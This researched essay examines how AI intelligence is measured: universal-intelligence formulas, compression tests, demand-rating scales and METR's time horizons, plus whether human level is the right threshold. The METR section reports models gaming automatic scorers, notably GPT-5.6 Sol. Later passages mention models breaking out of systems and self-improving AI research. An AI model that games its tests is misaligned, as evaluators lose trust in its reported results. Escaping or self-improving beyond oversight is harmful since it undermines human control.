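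- *E* contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", which is in effect a programming language.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

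Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Some rule like this is necessary because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify this one with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents that expect 10.

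*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that success in simple worlds may not be the best sign of intelligence, even if preferring simple explanations is a good habit. Most of what we want doctors and engineers to do, for example, takes place in complicated worlds.

The measure does avoid a human viewpoint. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but suggest that we might not do much better than some learning programs, since much of our brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses.

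### How the choice of language changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 2⁻³ (1/8) and 2⁻⁵ (1/32). An A-specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and a B-specialist does the opposite.

| | Length of A | Length of B | A-specialist's score | B-specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.031 |
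| Lengths swapped | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The A-specialist starts with four times the B-specialist's score. Swapping the lengths reverses the ranking, although the agents haven't changed and the environments work as before.

Real lengths can shift in this way because they depend on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a very short program. Legg and Hutter point out that changing machines adds at most the fixed number of bits needed to translate one language into the other, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. Ten extra bits barely change the length of a program a million bits long, but they divide the environment's weight by about a thousand, because the weights are powers of two.

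Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved the most damaging result about this definition of intelligence, which Hutter had helped to write. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. That machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as an agent acts exactly as the favoured agent would, but gives no more rewards after the first departure. A similar construction can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, close to zero on another.

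Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but they found no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but proved that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a machine to translate easily into some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard. In practice, a tester would pick a language that seems reasonable to programmers, so the measure would again depend on a human preference. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any weighting of environments is arbitrary, though it doesn't show that all sensible languages would give very different rankings.

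Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that produces each environment. We would have to try all the shorter programs, but some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, which a practical test could only approximate with a finite sample of environments. They compare this to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly but can only test for by looking for one pattern after another.

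### Compression and prediction

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues built a practical test on related ideas and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Zenil says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he wanted a test that isn't modeled on human intelligence. He thinks the ARC puzzles are, because they ask a system to continue a pattern as a person would. His test covers abstraction, inverse problems (working back from data to what produced them), and the prediction and generation of short sequences.

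Compressing data means describing it with something shorter. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 would fill a book, but a one-line program can produce them. Zenil sees the history of science as compression. Astronomers collected long records of the planets' positions, then found short laws that account for them.

The better a system predicts data, the more it can compress it. A system that gives the next symbol a probability *p* can record it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a symbol it considers 50% likely takes one bit and a symbol it gives a 1-in-1,024 chance takes ten. A random sequence can't be predicted or compressed, so testers can use a standard that doesn't depend on people, an ideal system that would predict everything that isn't random.

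Zenil's team tested leading models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and found that newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have optimised their models for human-centred tests, so the models seem more intelligent without being so at a deeper level. An auxiliary factor could instead explain the decline. Developers train newer chat models to converse and explain, which may make them worse at continuing bare strings of symbols but no worse at finding patterns.

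The decline also seems inconsistent with recent progress in mathematics. Zenil replies that the systems now solving old problems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools, which follow explicit rules of logic. If he is right, a test of the language model alone is a poor guide to the systems people use.

Calling this a test of superintelligence is harder to defend. Zenil uses the term for a system that is flawless at abstraction and prediction, but no computer program can be. Given any prediction program, we can construct a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. A computer can produce this sequence, so it isn't random, yet the program gets every term wrong. A superhuman system would therefore fall short of the ideal, as a weak one does.

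Beating people at compression wouldn't be enough to show superintelligence either, since ordinary file-compression programs can do that. The choice of reference machine also matters again for short sequences, because a few bits can change which of two sequences counts as simpler. And Zenil's choice to include abilities useful in science and leave out social intelligence is a human judgement about what matters.

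### Rating what a task demands

Another approach is to measure the tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a system that solves mazes. A score of 80% means little unless we know how hard the mazes were. The size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve is more informative, and stays the same if the examiner adds a hundred easy mazes. Anyone can measure a maze, so this result doesn't depend on people.

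There is no obvious way to compare the size of a maze with the number of steps in a proof. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) considered scales of this kind in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* but rejected them, partly for this reason. They wanted each level to mean the same thing for every ability, so that a 4 in logic is about as demanding as a 4 in history.

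The 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because a model may have memorised a familiar question and has more chances to make a mistake on a long one. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

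Each scale has instructions that describe every level and give three examples. GPT-4o followed these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, one scale at a time, producing 289,944 ratings. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are D" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it should succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the questions used for this scale correctly. If an examiner repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

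A model's ability score on these scales also doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. And a model's ability profile can explain why it fails a task. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

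To predict results on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models, using the questions' ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text, one of them a language model given extra training. They measured all three by AUROC, the chance that a program scores a question the model being tested got right higher than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages weighted toward the stronger models.

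| What was new | Demand ratings | Specially trained language model | Simple text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage over the language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a user most needs a prediction. They worked less well for reasoning models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. If so, the problem will be worse for the models of late 2026 until someone adds harder questions.

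The ability estimates for strong models also depend on an assumption. To make every curve come down eventually, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, far from any actual question. They assumed that success there would be zero and gave the point half the total weight.

### How much of the human remains in the ratings?

A program rates the questions, but the levels it assigns still refer to people. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues set the levels so that about one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They based these proportions partly on statistics about how many people reach each stage of education, and did not test the questions on a sample of the public. The scale for length uses the time a competent person would need.

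Human judgement shaped the list of abilities too, although the researchers drew on studies of animals and machines as well as people. Five of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's ratings by making their own, first separately and then in a meeting to settle large differences. Their final ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But colleagues on the same project may agree more readily with one another, and with instructions they helped to write, than outsiders would.

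The dependence on people matters most at the highest levels of the scales. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10 and beyond. By their rule of thumb, one person in a billion could answer a question at level 10, which is about eight people alive today. At level 11 it would be one in ten billion, which is fewer than one person alive today. A task that nobody can do would have no definite level, even if a machine could do it easily.

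Still, the models tended to do worse as most of the demands rose, even though the levels describe what is hard for people. If difficulty for machines were unrelated to difficulty for people, the ratings would have predicted very little. This is evidence in favour of comparing machines with people, at least on written questions like those in existing benchmarks.

### Letting results decide

Chess players avoid the problem of rating difficulty by playing one another. In the Elo system, a player with rating *R*_A can expect to score

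1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

per game against an opponent with rating *R*_B, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. A player who does better than expected gains points. No judge has to decide whether a move was good.

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks how a tester in 1970 might have measured progress in computer chess. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have tracked the programs' strength. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Games between programs still measured strength, and according to Manheim they show that programs took around a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best people.

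But ratings compare players only with others in the same pool, and they can hide a weakness like KataGo's. They are also available only for contests, which excludes most useful work.

Mathematics provides another check. A program such as Lean accepts a correct formal proof whoever wrote it, even if no person could have found it. If the problem is open, a model can't have memorised a published answer. According to Nautilus, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another that had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main idea, and professional mathematicians confirmed the result.

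A correct proof doesn't show how hard the problem was. Mathematicians usually judge difficulty by how long they have failed to solve a problem, so this measure still depends on people. Age is a rough guide, because a problem may stay open for 60 years after hundreds of people have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried. Each problem is also useful as a test only once, since models can learn from the published solution. A list of successes doesn't give a success rate unless someone also records the failed attempts.

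### When the examiners know less than the machine

Manheim's main argument is that outside contests and fields where answers can be checked, we often can't tell whether a system is slightly or vastly better than people, and sometimes we can't tell that it is better at all. Researchers usually test medical AI against the diagnoses of human experts. If a system finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the experts will have labelled the patient healthy, so the system's correct diagnosis counts as an error.

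Suppose experts label 1,000 scans and miss ten cancers. A system that copies the experts scores 100% against their labels, while one that gets every scan right scores 99%. The study of GPT-4's guesses about Reddit users had the same flaw.

Evaluators could use the patient's later health to correct the answer key, but Manheim doubts that anyone would check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the system correctly recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous, they won't prescribe it, so there will be no recovery to show that the system was right.

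Even a real-world outcome can have a ceiling. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, according to Manheim, but they have to obey the speed limit, so we can't see whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. If they were, it would be a sign of ability far beyond ours.

Manheim concludes that we won't know it when systems become superhuman in most fields, which probably goes too far. A hospital can look up which patients developed cancer, and a randomised trial can show that patients do better on a system's advice even if no doctor understands why. But such trials take years, and developers will have replaced the model by then. An ethics committee is also unlikely to approve a trial when doctors expect the advice to do harm. Manheim's argument is therefore strongest for new models and for advice that experts think is wrong.

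### Watching without a test

All these methods need someone to choose the tasks, or at least the contest, in advance. Biologists who study animals in the wild can instead wait and see what the animals do. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw a chimpanzee in Tanzania push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the insects that clung to them. Many scientists then believed that only people made tools, so there was little reason to test chimpanzees for this. As an example of the opposite approach, Burden says a dog would probably score nothing on a human intelligence test, partly because it can't read.

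An observer still needs some idea of what to look for. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, start from the idea, which they credit to William James, that intelligence is reaching a fixed goal by variable means. A system shows intelligence in this sense when it still gets the same result after something blocks its usual route. In one experiment, tadpoles with eyes on their tails could still learn from what they saw, even though the nerves from those eyes ran to the spinal cord instead of the brain.

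Pezzulo and Levin compare living things by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium follows the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the next century. But they don't reduce this to one number. A honeybee can navigate over long distances but plans only a short time ahead.

Researchers can observe AI in the same way by giving systems open-ended work and reading the records of what they do. The stories about GPT-4 recognising writers came from this kind of use, and METR's report on coordinating agents shows how much researchers can learn from such records. This is a good way to find abilities nobody thought to test.

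Observing behaviour without a test is a poor way to measure abilities. One sighting proves that a chimpanzee can fish for termites, but it doesn't show how many chimpanzees can or how often they fail. If a model never does something in a thousand conversations, it may lack the ability or may never have had a reason to use it. Observers are also more likely to notice behaviour they already have a word for, so human expectations affect the results even when there is no test.

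AI researchers have one advantage over Goodall. They can often return a model to the same point in a task and run it a thousand times to measure how often it repeats a behavior they saw once. That rate applies only to the situation they repeated, and they still need a scale to judge how impressive it is.

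## What does task length in human hours tell us about AI?

We can judge how impressive a piece of work is, even if nobody planned it as a test, by asking how long a person would need to do it. METR, which reported on the coordinating agents, used this idea to build the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

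### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score all of them. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

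To find out how long people need, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

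Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve for each model:

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index. The values of *h* and *β* are the ones that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

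Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. It should succeed on about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the expression inside σ equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to that expression, so we halve four hours 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 times, which gives about 48 minutes. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is just over a minute.

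Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. The 80% figure answers part of this objection, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Someone who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100 therefore can't learn from the chart which tasks are safe to give it.

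### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the new horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
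| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

All these figures predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

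Estimates of how fast horizons are growing depend on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR's January figures, also from before the correction, give 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

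The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of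 the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

The time horizon is a good measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. One reason to expect this is that a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that models seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

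*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple version of this idea, in which a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then succeed on 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 77 minutes, so its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long. Measured 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which suggests that length isn't the only thing that makes tasks hard, since models also fail some short tasks.

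The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well when tasks vary greatly in length. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates, on tasks that took people from one second to 30 hours. But a measure can predict well over such a wide range and still be a poor guide to which of two tasks of similar length is harder.

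Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which was close to a straight line outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the flat stretch in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of their apparent progress in that period may be an artifact of measuring difficulty in human time.

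Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty for AI. METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and sometimes completed the rest. A "50% chance" is therefore an average over tasks, and someone who gives the model the same two-hour job every week may find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. One reader of METR's chart noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. Each group contained few tasks, so this difference could be partly chance.

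Outside METR's suite, how long a task takes people can be completely unrelated to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points to simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and models get wrong, and to work that would take people an extremely long time but takes an AI very little. Reading a clock takes a person a few seconds, but the best model gets only about half of ClockBench right, so a suite of only clock-reading tasks would give that model a horizon of a few seconds.

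Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks, but they consider human time a flawed basis for the whole measure, as Marcus explains in *The latest AI scaling graph*. One task is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It has a 3,000-word specification, and experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task like this can take a long time because it has many details to get right, even if none is very hard. METR rules out the most obvious cases. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them separately. But a single program can also contain a lot of routine work, and its tedium may not affect people and models equally.

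### Messy work and other kinds of work

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. To see how much this helps models, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seemed to shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth.

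None of these tasks was as messy as many real jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements, and that none of the tasks involve cooperating or competing with others. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

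AI's success at a task depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR found similar exponential growth in task horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes for one kind of work and weeks for another.

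A horizon also depends on how the model has to answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning first. That estimate uses different tasks from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Horizons also shifted when METR ran its original tasks on new testing software. o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, though changes of this size were within the margin of error.

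### Whose hours?

In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing real problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. An experienced colleague who already knows the project might finish it in less than half an hour.

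Witkin also criticises METR for relying on a small, biased group of people. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so typical programmers might have needed longer. If so, METR's horizons are too short for a comparison with typical programmers, though still too long for one with experts working on their own code.

This difference is central to a dispute over how models perform inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take humans about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Naam calculates that extending METR's trend would give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, at the same success rate.

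Researchers at these companies know their projects well, so the gap between contractors and maintainers could explain much of this. The remaining discrepancy would be roughly twofold if that gap is a factor of 18, but seven- or eightfold if it is a factor of five. Naam also had no METR measurements for the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from a general capability index. His comparison is therefore better evidence that METR's hours don't correspond to hours of an expert's work than that METR measured its own tasks badly.

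The companies' results also look less modest at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably about two hours, several times their 16-minute horizon at 80%. The task lengths are estimates of how long people would have needed, because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

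### What happens when the tasks run out

The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. The enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, while the rest had estimated times. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon came with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

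METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. Marcus replies that models have exhausted the suite only at the 50% success level, and that it is still far from exhausted at 80%. He is right, and Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well inside the range the tasks cover. But the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so choices about long tasks can still affect it. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher than published, though it was very unsure of this.

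Cheating can affect the horizon more than any of these choices. A model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious attempts by hand. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. If METR counts those attempts as failures, it assumes that the model couldn't have done the work without cheating. If it counts them as successes, it credits the model with work it didn't do. There are so few long tasks that a handful of such attempts can change the horizon this much.

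More long tasks would make the estimates less noisy, but hours become harder to interpret as tasks grow. One person can do an eight-hour task in a day, but a 10,000-hour project would take them about five years, and hardly anyone would do it alone. Someone working alone would have to learn several specialists' jobs, so they might need far more hours than a team of specialists. The team would lose time to meetings and explaining the work to one another. The same project can therefore have two very different lengths, and nothing about the project makes one of them correct. METR's rule against counting separate problems as one long task doesn't solve this, because large projects do divide into parts, and deciding how to divide them is some of the hardest work.

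The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Since May 2024, they have made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate how much work this took, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, but METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, so someone who already knew which ideas would work could have done the same task in far fewer hours.

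### Why researchers still use it

The strongest evidence for the measure is that its trend has proved more reliable than its individual values. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in the horizons tend to affect all models together. For example, if the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long, but the time horizons take to double stays about the same. They also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, calculated without the very short tasks, agreed with the longer trend since 2019.

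In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether the trend depends on how the analysis treats human times. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, but about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. This makes a task look shorter than it is, because people who gave up after hours of work don't count. Accounting for failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the time it takes the horizons to double never changed by more than 10%.

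Measuring tasks in human time also lets researchers compare models too far apart in ability for any ordinary benchmark. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that questions easy enough for GPT-2 would be too easy to measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined several sets of tasks on one scale. A general index can do this too, but the difference between a minute's work and a day's is easier to understand than a gain of five points. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, though she says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

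METR has also tried measuring in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. This measure avoids classing each attempt as a success or a failure, and it counts the cost of running experiments. On the NanoGPT speedrun, six models had expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,300. But the calculation still depends on human hours, because METR multiplied its estimate of 16 hours by an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The measure also covers only one project so far.

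The doubling time could still be wrong if the errors differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Checking this would require data on who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

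## Is human level the right threshold for forecasts and safety tests?

Even with a perfect trend line for AI progress, a forecaster would have to decide which point on it matters most. Many choose the point at which AI matches people at everything, or nearly everything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this is too late. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them". His main example is hacking. He says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which lets them affect the world without a body.

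Pachocki relies partly on internal results that outsiders can't check, and his company sells the models. But his central claim doesn't depend on those results. Cars transformed cities even though they can't climb stairs, and AI could likewise have large effects without matching every human ability.

People use "human level" to refer to several different events. AI might speed up scientific research, break into a power company or put many people out of work, and each requires a different set of abilities. Whether AI systems can suffer may not depend on human-level ability either, since most people think animals can suffer. A missing ability is reassuring only if the danger requires it, and a model that is bad at reading clocks could still attack a hospital's computers.

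### Research without a complete researcher

Suppose one in five of an experienced scientist's ideas works, but only one in 50 of a model's does, because the model has poor judgement. If the model can test 50 ideas for what it costs the scientist to test five, each will find one good idea on average. The model makes up for its poor judgement with more attempts. Chess programs similarly beat champions by searching far more moves, probably without matching the champions' intuition.

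This works only if experiments need little compute and someone can recognise a good result. Nobody can make 50 attempts at an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month.

Where attempts can't replace a skill, people can supply it, but they then limit the pace. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer program can run, describes the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*),

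where *f* is the share of the work that AI does and *s* is how many times as fast as people it does it. If AI works 100 times as fast, the whole project goes about twice as fast when AI does half the work, nine times as fast when it does 90% and 50 times as fast when it does 99%. So an AI that can't do a tenth of a researcher's work could still speed up research enormously. But even an infinitely fast AI couldn't do better than a factor of ten until it took over some of the remaining tenth. The formula also assumes that people can keep up with the extra results they have to check, which may be too optimistic.

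Human level may not be enough for a large speed-up either. An AI that matched a scientist in every respect, including speed and cost, would be like one more scientist. Any dramatic effect would come from the ways AI already exceeds people, such as working faster and running as many copies.

Pachocki worries most about research on AI itself. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a reply to his essay, points out that AI doesn't have to be better than humans at everything before it can improve all its abilities. A model that was very good at AI research might be able to repair its own weaknesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers whether automating this research could compress years of progress into months or less. It expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, though it stresses the uncertainty. Whether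 AI automates all of the research or only most of it could decide whether there is an intelligence explosion, because by Amdahl's law the parts that aren't automated limit the overall speedup.

Some researchers think AI has already begun to improve itself without reaching human level. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said AI can already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, while 22% said AGI already exists, so at least a few must hold the first view but not the second.

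### The same question with two answers

Definitions based on human ability can also move a forecast by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. One group forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast full automation of labour, "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded roles such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

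The participants' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Yet an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation better too.

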